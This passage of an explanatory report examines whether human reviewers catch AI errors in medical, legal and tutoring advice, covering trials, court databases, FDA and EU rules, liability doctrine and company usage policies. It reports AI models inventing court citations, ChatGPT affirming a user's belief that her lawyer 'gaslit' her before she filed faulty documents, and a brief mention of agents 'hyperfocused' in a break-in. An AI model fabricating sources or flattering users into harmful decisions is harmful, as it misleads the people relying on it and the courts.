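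The customer usually still needs a professional to act on a result, which should provide another check. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing* gives the example of Aoife, a woman whose raw data appeared to show a harmful BRCA1 variant. Her surgeon booked an operation based on that result. Her family doctor had also referred her to a genetics clinic, which repeated the test, found no such variant and prevented the surgery. The surgeon could have asked for a second test, but only the genetics clinic had a routine for confirming the result.

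### Comparing a chatbot with these products

The four products share several features that made direct sale workable, or at least plausible. A general chatbot, meaning one that answers questions on any subject, has few of them:

| Feature | Defibrillator | Self-fitting hearing aid | Statin questionnaire | Authorised genetic report | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
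| Measures the user instead of relying on a description | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Limited set of outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Built-in block | On the shock | Little need for one | On the purchase | On unvalidated results | Inconsistent |
| Tests with lay users | Trained volunteers | Yes | Yes | Of understanding | A few, mostly after release |

The second row may matter most. A defibrillator reads the heart rhythm directly, so the rescuer doesn't have to describe it, whereas a chatbot depends on the runner to mention her flight. The statin app falls between the two because it requires a cholesterol result but relies on the buyer's own answers for much of the rest.

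The genetic tests show why a limited set of outputs matters. The authorised report and the raw data can come from the same saliva sample, but only the report's results have been validated one by one. A chatbot's answers resemble the raw data because nobody can validate each one in advance. But a company can map every possible path through a questionnaire and test it before the first sale. Some companies working on nonprescription drugs plan to give the FDA such a map, according to the transcript from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy.

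Chatbots have some blocks, such as refusing a request or showing a crisis line, although ChatGPT Health's crisis banner proved unreliable. They also can't dispense prescription drugs, so someone who gets bad advice about a dangerous pill still has to go through a pharmacy to get it. But these blocks, like those in the table, prevent people from doing something, and the greatest danger for the runner is that she does nothing. A defibrillator can withhold a shock, but no device can stop her from staying at home if a chatbot wrongly reassures her.

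User testing is the easiest feature for AI companies to adopt. Bean and colleagues in effect ran a self-selection study, in which people using a chatbot chose the right level of care less than half the time. The figure in TACTiC was 90.7%, but the two are not directly comparable because TACTiC's figure covered only people who had passed the app's screening, and the question they faced was much simpler. The checks that OpenAI describes rely heavily on physicians judging the model's answers, which is closer to checking that a drug label is accurate than to testing whether buyers follow it. Apple's study app comes closer to the second kind of test.

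People have always been free to consult medical encyclopedias, and nobody runs such trials on them. This is a good argument for letting a chatbot explain what a blood clot is without a trial. It is a weaker argument for letting the chatbot interpret a woman's symptoms and tell her to rest, because trials had to show that the statin app could do that part of the doctor's work.

A more practical difficulty is that an AI company may replace its model before a study as long as TACTiC is finished, whereas a pill stays the same. People in TACTiC took the drug for up to six months, and AstraZeneca's programme has included 18 consumer studies. Companies could avoid much of this problem by testing a part of the product that doesn't change. For a swollen calf, a developer could use a fixed set of questions about travel, hormones and earlier clots, and a fixed rule that certain answers always lead to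 advice to be examined that day. The model could put the questions in plain language and explain the result, but it could not change the rule.

Such a product would resemble the statin app more than ChatGPT, and Utah applies the same idea to prescribing with its short lists of approved drugs. The product would cover far fewer problems than ChatGPT, and the developer would have to build and test a separate set of safety questions for each one. It would also have to recognise when to ask them, since a user with a clot may ask only how long a muscle strain takes to heal. A trial would therefore need to include people who open with the wrong question and count those who never reach the safety questions.

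## Lawyers and teachers as intermediaries

Most of the evidence so far comes from medicine, but lawyers and teachers work differently as safeguards. The opponent and the judge also read what a lawyer files in court, and may catch errors the lawyer missed. A teacher has to check whether an answer is right and also protect the pupil's learning, because even a correct answer can leave the pupil with nothing to work out.

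### How an invented case gets past a lawyer

Suppose a tenant's lawyer wants to argue that a landlord must return a deposit, and asks an AI model for earlier court decisions that support the argument. The model may return a case that doesn't exist, with plausible parties, a court, a year and a quotation. The citation looks just like a real one, but the lawyer can find out that it's fake in a minute or two by looking it up.

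Lawyers can easily check whether a case exists, so when an invented one reaches a court, the lawyer probably didn't check. Automation bias is a likely reason. "AI is just too good — but not perfect", says Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, in OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several decisions the other side had cited, and the court couldn't find them either. As Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026), the judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

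An opponent has the strongest reason to check citations, since a fake case discredits the other side. The clerks who help the judge research the ruling also look up cases, and a judge may notice that a decision sounds wrong. But any of them can miss a fake case. An opponent without a lawyer may not know how to check a citation, and Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) notes that fake citations have come from prosecutors and even judges. Checking also takes up court time while the United States is short of federal judges, as Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* points out.

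This second check covers only part of a lawyer's work. Judges don't read most contracts or wills when lawyers draft them, or letters advising clients not to sue. An opponent has no reason to point out a mistake that hurts only the lawyer's client. Hicks counts arguments that quietly harm the client among AI's legal errors. If the tenant's lawyer overlooks the best argument because the AI left it out, the landlord's lawyer won't raise it, and the judge will mostly rule on the arguments the two sides present. The tenant depends on one professional to catch that kind of omission, as the runner with the sore calf depends on her doctor.

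Finding a fake case doesn't always remove the error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who took the quotation marks off invented quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, someone deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims that rested on them, which the court called a cover-up. Software can confirm that a case exists, but someone still has to read it to check whether it supports the argument. The physicians in Chanda's experiment had a similar problem with genuine passages that matched the subject but didn't prove the answer.

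### What the case database counts

Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. In one entry, from Hawaii in 2024, a person without a lawyer received a warning over two fabricated cases, two false quotations and two misstatements of law.

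*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026. In the most recent breakdown, which the legal data company Vaquill made from the database's file on 12 October, 885 of 1,492 American entries involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The split was about the same in June, when UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put it at 60% to 40%.

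These counts alone don't establish that lawyers are more careful, because an error rate also requires the number of documents each group files. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) gives the number of federal court cases, which is a rough substitute. In the 2025 financial year, people without lawyers took part in 41,490 civil cases, or 16.8% of the total (excluding prisoners' cases), which leaves about 205,000 cases with lawyers on both sides. If the whole database came from courts like these, a case with a self-represented person would be more than seven times as likely to produce an entry as a case with lawyers on both sides.

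However, the database also covers state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation and where far more people represent themselves. If those courts heard two self-represented cases for every case with lawyers, the same counts would mean lawyers had the worse rate. A fair comparison would also require data on how many documents each group files, how many of them involve AI, and how often courts notice fake citations and write about them.

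Even a true error rate wouldn't measure the share of an AI's errors that lawyers catch. If an AI gives a lawyer ten invented cases and the lawyer deletes nine, only the tenth can enter the database, and only if someone notices it. The database therefore shows that lawyers sometimes fail to check, but not whether they catch a third of an AI's errors, as the physicians did in Chanda's and Biro's experiments, or nearly all of them.

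The cases show that buying a specialist tool is not enough. The database doesn't identify the tool in most entries involving American lawyers, but Vaquill found 117 that name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product for lawyers. In one appeal decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal research service Westlaw.

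The number of new cases has fallen in 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, which would mean the improvement came from the software and not from lawyers checking more. Subtler errors may also be replacing invented case law. Courts would be less likely to notice those errors, so the count could fall faster than the harm.

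### What legal aid lawyers did with AI

Legal aid lawyers help people who can't afford a lawyer. For *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, Chien and Kim (2025) gave 91 people up to two months of access to paid AI tools. Afterwards, 90% said they were more productive, and 75% intended to keep using the tools. The productivity gains may have been modest, since Law360 reports that only a quarter described a medium to high increase.

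Everyone in Chien and Kim's trial had AI, and the results are the participants' own estimates. The researchers randomly chose some participants to receive extra support, including office hours and examples from colleagues, and this group had better results on several measures. The trial is good evidence that support helps people use the tools, but weak evidence about the quality of their legal work, because a lawyer can feel more productive while missing errors.

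The participants managed the risk by using AI mainly to summarise documents, do preliminary research, write first drafts and turn legal language into plain English. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar caution in interviews with 17 American public defence workers, who considered AI least suitable for courtroom work and defence strategy.

Choosing when to use a model is a safeguard, but experiments on reviewers usually leave it out because the researchers decide which answers the reviewers see. A legal aid lawyer can use AI to summarise a long lease and then decide on the tenant's defence without it. The tenant could do the same, but may not know which task is riskier to give to AI.

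Citizens Advice, a British charity, puts two people between its AI assistant, Caddy, and the client. According to Stanford Law School, an adviser asks Caddy about a client's problem, and Caddy searches only the government's website and the charity's own guidance before drafting an answer. A supervisor then edits, approves or rejects the draft before the adviser can rely on it. The adviser may be a trainee, so the supervisor is more likely to know the answer.

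### Lawsuits written without a lawyer

People who use a legal chatbot directly struggle to describe their case, just as patients do. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* reports an analysis of more than 3,800 queries that over 1,000 people sent to a legal tool built on GPT-4. 70% of the queries included no factual context. A lawyer would have asked for the lease, the dates and any letters before answering.

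Shah and Levy found that self-represented people accounted for about 11% of federal civil cases from 2005 to 2022, before the share rose to 16.8% in 2025. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in simpler disputes, such as civil rights and consumer credit. The number of cases with lawyers didn't fall, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs had not replaced a lawyer with a chatbot.

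It is hard to tell how many people without lawyers used AI. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, including some that lawyers wrote. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that detectors often produce false alarms, especially for non-native English speakers. The single flag among the 800 older complaints is good evidence that this detector rarely does, but the sample included too few complaints from people without lawyers to show that this holds for them.

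The choice of detector settings is a more serious problem. Stanford HAI's researchers found that one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. After calibrating their method on filings known to contain AI fabrications, they found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from the county.

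In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) flagged self-represented people's complaints that an AI had probably helped to write, based on signs such as even sentence lengths and words that AI models use often. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in the others. But among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the rest. Only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment for one side, too few to compare how often people won.

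Shah and Levy, by contrast, found that outcomes for self-represented people had hardly changed overall. The two results are compatible because flagged complaints made up less than a fifth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so their higher dismissal rate would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 percentage points. Recent cases that are still open could also change the results.

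AI may have made weak claims look stronger or encouraged people to file claims they would otherwise have dropped. Part of a lawyer's job is to advise some clients not to sue. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), two lawyers describe an insurer's allegation that a woman filed 74 documents with ChatGPT's help after a lawyer had declined to reopen her settled case. But lawyers also turn away good claims that are too small to cover their fees, so some people who now file by themselves may be right to do so.

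Neither study compares these plaintiffs with similar people who had a lawyer, so they can't show how much a lawyer would have helped. They do show that courts have more to check. By mid-2025, a self-represented case generated 23.3 court record entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because the number of cases also grew, the total number of these entries per court rose by 158%. Cases were not taking longer to finish, so courts seem to have coped so far. But if the volume keeps growing, judges and clerks will have less time to look up each citation.

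### Tutors who approved an AI's messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial in which tutors reviewed every AI-drafted message before the pupil saw it. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a text chat. Some chats were with a human tutor alone. In the others, LearnLM drafted each message, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

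The tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Pupils in these chats did about as well as pupils with a human tutor, and possibly better when they moved on to a new topic:

| | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the same question correctly on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
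| Answered the first question on the next topic correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning because pupils answered that question without help. The advantage of LearnLM's chats over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that the chats were better at 93.6%. They followed pupils only as far as the next topic, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasted.

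The tutors found no harmful messages and only five factual errors, or about one in 700 drafts. That is probably a lower bound, because they checked for errors only in the drafts they had edited or replaced, and would have missed any in the drafts they sent unchanged. If the tutors had caught only one error in three, as the physicians did with Biro's draft replies, there would have been about 15 errors, still only 0.4% of the drafts. LearnLM also had an easier task than a medical chatbot, because the platform gave it the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it.

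The tutors' edits drew more on their knowledge of pupils than on their knowledge of maths. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood or become frustrated, and another 20% changed the tone. The tutors made roughly 80 edits to the pace for every factual error.

These edits may well have kept pupils engaged, but no pupils used LearnLM without a tutor's approval, so the trial can't show how much the edits improved learning. It also can't show how much time the system saved tutors, because they moved between the two kinds of chat during the same lessons. Most tutors said the system was most useful for helping them support several pupils at once. Since a poor maths hint does little lasting damage, schools could test whether reviewing a sample of messages works as well as reviewing every message, with much less risk than Utah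 faces with prescriptions.

### Advising the tutor or answering the pupil

*Tutor CoPilot*, a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues, tested an arrangement closer to medical decision support such as AI Consult in Kenya. The AI suggested what a human tutor might say next, and the tutor decided whether to use it. The trial involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was nine points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

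*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which pupils used AI directly. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, a version designed to give hints, or only their usual materials. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the hint version scored 127% higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same.

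The ordinary chatbot gave pupils solutions when they asked, so they could finish the exercises without learning the method. They also didn't realise they had learned less. A fact-checker would not have prevented this, because correct solutions could have had the same effect. Anthropic's policy leaves ordinary tutoring off its list of uses that need expert review. That makes sense if the main danger is a wrong answer, but it doesn't address this kind of harm.

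The design of the hint version seems to have prevented most of the harm by leaving the pupil with something to work out. No teacher approved its messages during the lessons, which is evidence against the idea that AI helps pupils when a teacher is involved and harms them when they use it alone. Teachers had contributed beforehand, by supplying solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to help with each problem. LearnLM had similar information and an instruction not to reveal the answer.

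Human tutors may still add something, since the hint version did not raise exam scores while the two systems with tutors improved learning. But the trials used different models, pupils and tests. They also compared AI with different alternatives, which were pupils' ordinary materials in Bastani's trial and qualified teachers in LearnLM's. To measure what the tutor adds, researchers would have to give pupils the same hint-based AI with and without a tutor's approval, then test them later without help.

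A hint-based tool protects only the pupils who use it. Bastani and colleagues decided which version of the tool each pupil had in the classroom, but at home a pupil who wants the answer can open an ordinary chatbot. Teachers can have pupils do some of their work in class without AI to see who has learned the method.

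## Who answers for the advice: device law, licences, liability and company terms

A doctor who wrongly sends a patient home risks being sued and losing their licence, while a tutor who approves a bad maths hint risks little. The threat of such penalties is supposed to make professionals check an AI's answers. A model has no licence or savings to lose, so courts, regulators and contracts determine whether the company, the professional or the patient bears the losses from its mistakes.

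### What a reviewer stands to lose

An injured patient who sues has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent colleague and that this caused the injury. A licensing board can act without a lawsuit and take away the doctor's right to practise. Insurers usually pay malpractice claims, so the board may be the greater personal threat to the doctor.

The threat of a claim or complaint gives doctors less reason to check a model's advice as the model improves. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a careful check takes two minutes of a doctor's time, worth $5, and that each missed error costs the doctor $300 on average, allowing for the small chance of a claim or complaint. If the model is wrong 5% of the time and the doctor catches 65% of its errors, each check saves the doctor 0.05 × 0.65 × $300, or about $10. At a 1% error rate, it saves about $2, which is less than the $5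 the check costs, so a doctor who cared only about money would stop checking.

Most mistakes never lead to a claim. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared the records of hospital patients in New York with malpractice claims and found that fewer than 2% of injuries caused by negligence led to a claim.

Liability can also discourage doctors from following good AI advice. Legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) argued in *JAMA* that a doctor who follows standard care is fairly safe from being sued, even if an AI recommended something better. The safest way for a doctor to use AI is then to confirm what he or she already planned to do. That would raise the wrongful override rate in cases where the AI's advice is better than the doctor's plan.

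In an experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) described to mock jurors a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, but only 50% did when the AI had missed it too. Real juries hear far more than a short description, so the percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. If the pattern does, reviewers are least likely to be held liable for the errors they share with the model, which are also the errors that go uncaught.

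### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the professional's ability to check the answer decides whether some software needs the FDA's attention at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took certain decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

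- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or body sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is meant to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she doesn't mainly rely on the software.

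The FDA applies the first criterion to any picture that software analyses for a medical purpose, not only hospital scans, so a tool that assessed a phone photograph of the runner's calf would still be a device.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it again on 29 January. The law firm Covington considers the changes helpful but not a fundamental shift. Under the 2022 version, software had to offer the doctor a list of options, even when only one made sense. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. The old rule may not have protected patients much, since the ranked list in Spitzer's trial did particularly badly when its first suggestion was wrong.

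As Covington points out, the FDA doesn't say how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. One of the FDA's examples allows a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". For the runner, a clot is not highly improbable, so a tool that returned only "muscle strain" shouldn't qualify. But a model that misses a possible clot will also miss the reason to offer a second diagnosis.

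Small changes to a product can put it back under device oversight, as some of the FDA's paired examples show:

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still does |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Also analyses the scan itself |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |

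The FDA doesn't accept that a doctor can independently review software's recommendation in an emergency, when time is short, and it cites automation bias as part of the reason. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and show the doctor which of the patient's details are missing.

However, the fourth criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer can meet it without showing that doctors actually review the software's recommendations. The guidance says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing", and it sets no minimum share of errors that doctors must catch. In Chanda's study, physicians could read the passages behind every answer but still caught only about a third of the errors. Some exemption is reasonable, because requiring a trial of every drug-interaction checker would delay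 many useful tools. But meeting the criterion gives the FDA no evidence that a doctor will catch a model's mistakes.

### The same recommendation, given to a patient

In its January revision of the guidance, the FDA writes that software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers will "meet the definition of a device". The revision announced no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers, and Covington describes it as silent on tools for consumers. Existing policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers, and under some of them the agency leaves low-risk products alone. In drafts of the earlier guidance, the FDA proposed doing the same for some decision support aimed at patients, but it dropped that proposal from the final version in 2022.

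An example in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, shows that whether software is regulated as a device can depend on who uses it. Software that identifies which class of over-the-counter allergy drug would suit a patient is exempt if a professional uses it. Software that gave the same recommendation to the patient would meet the definition of a device, even though the patient can buy the drug without a professional.

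ChatGPT answers medical questions from millions of people without FDA clearance, probably because American law defines a medical device by its maker's intended use. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", though the FDA can also consider how a company designs and promotes a product. Defining devices this way creates an odd incentive. A company that openly built a blood clot checker for patients, with fixed safety questions and a trial to support it, would risk device regulation. It would have a better chance of avoiding regulation if it offered a general chatbot and said it wasn't for diagnosis, although patients may ask both products the same question.

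### Oversight as a duty in Europe

In the United States, a regulatory requirement falls away when a professional can review the output. The European Union's AI Act instead requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that decides school admissions, evaluates learning, sorts emergency patients or helps judges apply the law, as well as AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment.

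The Act divides the work of oversight between the developer and the organisation using the system. The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its output and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. The organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties resemble two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, the power to change the outcome and enough knowledge to see when to do so.

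The EU AI Act doesn't specify how many errors a human overseer must catch. Its closest equivalent to a rule on independent checking applies to biometric identification, where at least two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI until December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

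Even then, the duties would not cover many of the relevant conversations. The list includes courts but not law firms, so it leaves out a lawyer who uses AI to advise the tenant. The runner's chatbot would be covered only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose, so Europe has the same gap as the United States. For doctors who use an approved device, the European approach is better as written, because their hospital has to give them the time and authority to disagree with the device.

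### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

In American law, the maker of a dangerous product normally has to warn the people who use it. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet that duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient, can weigh the risk and decides what to pass on. If the doctor forgets to warn the patient, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but not a failure-to-warn claim against the company.

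Courts have made exceptions where the doctor plays a smaller part. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), a woman had a stroke after using the contraceptive pill, the same kind of medicine the runner takes, and the highest court in Massachusetts held that the maker had to warn users directly. The court reasoned that women often chose the pill themselves and might see the prescribing doctor only once a year. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to let a company rely on the doctrine after advertising a contraceptive implant directly to women.

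Legal scholars have considered whether an AI developer could use the same defence. If the runner's doctor consulted a model that missed the clot, the developer could argue that it had warned the doctor about such errors and that the doctor made the decision. The argument is plausible for a tool whose weaknesses are known and specific. A doctor who reads on a drug label that a pill raises the risk of clots in women who smoke can ask the patient whether she smokes. A warning that a model "can make mistakes" doesn't help the doctor decide which answer to doubt, and a doctor who knows medicine well may still know almost nothing about why the model fails.

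The doctrine protects a developer only against claims that it failed to warn. A patient can still argue that the developer designed the product badly, though American courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. The doctrine also doesn't protect a company that advises patients directly, so companies have a legal reason to prefer releasing AI through professionals, whether or not those professionals catch errors.

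The EU is moving the other way. From 9 December 2026, its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. A developer's liability to an injured patient wouldn't shrink because someone else's mistake, such as a careless doctor's, contributed to the harm. The patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

### Blame without control

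If the law shifts responsibility for harm to professionals, they need a real chance to prevent it. Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which human operators lack that chance but take the blame when an automated system fails. This protects the system and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over an aircraft they had rarely flown by hand at that height.

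A doctor with 20 seconds per case is in a similar position. The arrangement is unfair, and it also weakens safety because the party best able to fix the model has less reason to do so. The runner's doctor can't retrain a model that omits questions about flights, but the developer can, and a single fix would protect every later patient.

Removing the doctor's liability altogether would also be a mistake, because the developer can't measure the runner's calves. It would be sensible to hold doctors responsible for what they could have noticed in the time they had, and developers for errors that a competent doctor would probably have missed. Courts would need evidence about both kinds of error, and the catch rates in earlier sections suggest that competent doctors would miss many.

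### Therapy laws and the FDA's mental-health meeting

Illinois requires a responsible human and also limits what AI may do. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists can use AI for administrative work, and for some support tasks if the client consents. AI may draft treatment plans only if the therapist reviews and approves them, and it may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

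Illinois's ban on chatbot conversations with therapy clients applies even when a therapist supervises them. In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's messages soon after it sent them and could take over. An Illinois therapist couldn't offer that service. The ban may be wise for clients in danger of suicide, but it seems stricter than the risk requires for someone practising a breathing exercise.

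Yet the law may not cover the chatbots people are most likely to use, because it is aimed at services offered as therapy and exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. A person who tells a general chatbot about a panic attack may have much the same conversation as they would with one of those services, even though no therapist is involved. As with the FDA's concept of intended use, how a company describes its product can matter more than what the product does.

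The FDA has considered a more gradual approach. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss mental-health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had yet authorised. The FDA asked the panel about a hypothetical AI therapist for adults with depression, first prescribed by a clinician and then sold over the counter to people without a diagnosis. In the first version, a clinician has at least confirmed the depression and can follow the patient up. In the second, the product itself has to recognise when someone is suicidal or has a different illness. Panel members raised such risks and wanted ways to bring in a human. Their advice doesn't bind the FDA, but the agency was right to ask what the product must do without a clinician.

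### Suing the company

Courts are now hearing claims about advice that no professional reviewed. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in California, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs. To win, a patient in this position generally has to prove that the advice caused the delay, which is hard if he might have waited anyway.

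In a more unusual case, the insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented her from reopening it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and went back to court with ChatGPT's help, filing documents herself that included one fabricated citation.

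Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. Two Illinois laws might support the last claim. One, from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law, and the other, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 law the obvious fit, but Nippon relied on the older one. People may represent themselves under these laws, but an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would have broken them.

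OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that widens access to justice, and that it predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Kalish thinks the company is being inconsistent. That is a little unfair, since a legal textbook can also be useful without having any intent. Nippon makes a better argument, that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes. But that is a product liability argument, and the claims Kalish describes are not product liability claims. Nippon also cites OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, which described the company's agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

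The case was still pending in October 2026. It is an awkward test of licensing law, because courts have justified that law as protection for clients. In an 1841 case that Kalish cites, the Illinois Supreme Court wanted to protect people from the ignorance of "pretenders". Here Nippon is suing, not the person who received the advice, and it wants compensation for the cost of fighting her. A victory could make OpenAI more careful about weak lawsuits, but it might do nothing for a user who gave up a good claim because of ChatGPT's advice.

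### What the companies' terms require

AI companies also assign responsibility by contract. Under Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), a business that used Claude in giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review the content first. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that such requirements applied when the model's output reached consumers, not in dealings between businesses.

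The version that took effect on 12 November 2026 applies the duty to "anyone who uses our products to make a High-risk AI Recommendation". *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this version explicitly mentions people using Anthropic's own apps, which the 2025 version did not. The reviewer remains responsible for the accuracy of the advice, and the recipient must be told that AI helped produce it.

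The rule probably isn't aimed at people who, like the runner, ask about themselves, although its literal wording includes them. She already knows that Claude's answer came from an AI, so the disclosure duty only makes sense when one person is advising another. The policy's history also supports this reading, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules. However, none of the listed exclusions covers people in her position, and Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

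OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reports that many users mistakenly took this to mean ChatGPT would stop answering such questions. The law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* interprets the change mainly as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such terms as shifting responsibility to users.

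In the version effective 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) instead prohibit "building or offering AI tools that provide others with" such advice without a professional. This doesn't cover the runner, because she is asking for herself. A separate rule prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as medicine, law, education and insurance without human review. OpenAI doesn't define "appropriate involvement", so it is unclear whether a doctor must read each answer or can approve the tool's design once. Anthropic's rule is stricter, because someone has to review each recommendation before it is delivered.

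Both policies regulate customers, and neither requires the company to have a professional oversee its own chatbot. If a start-up built a symptom checker on Claude, Anthropic would require a qualified person to review each assessment before the patient saw it. But the runner can ask the same model the same question in Claude's own app with no reviewer. The companies have some grounds for the difference, because they can test and monitor their own apps, while a customer might instruct the model to play a confident doctor. That is a reason to ask customers for evidence that their product is safe, but it doesn't explain why every answer needs review in a customer's app and not in the company's own.

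The terms can't settle every dispute either. They are an agreement between the company and its user, and Nippon never agreed to them.

### Approvals in 1.2 seconds

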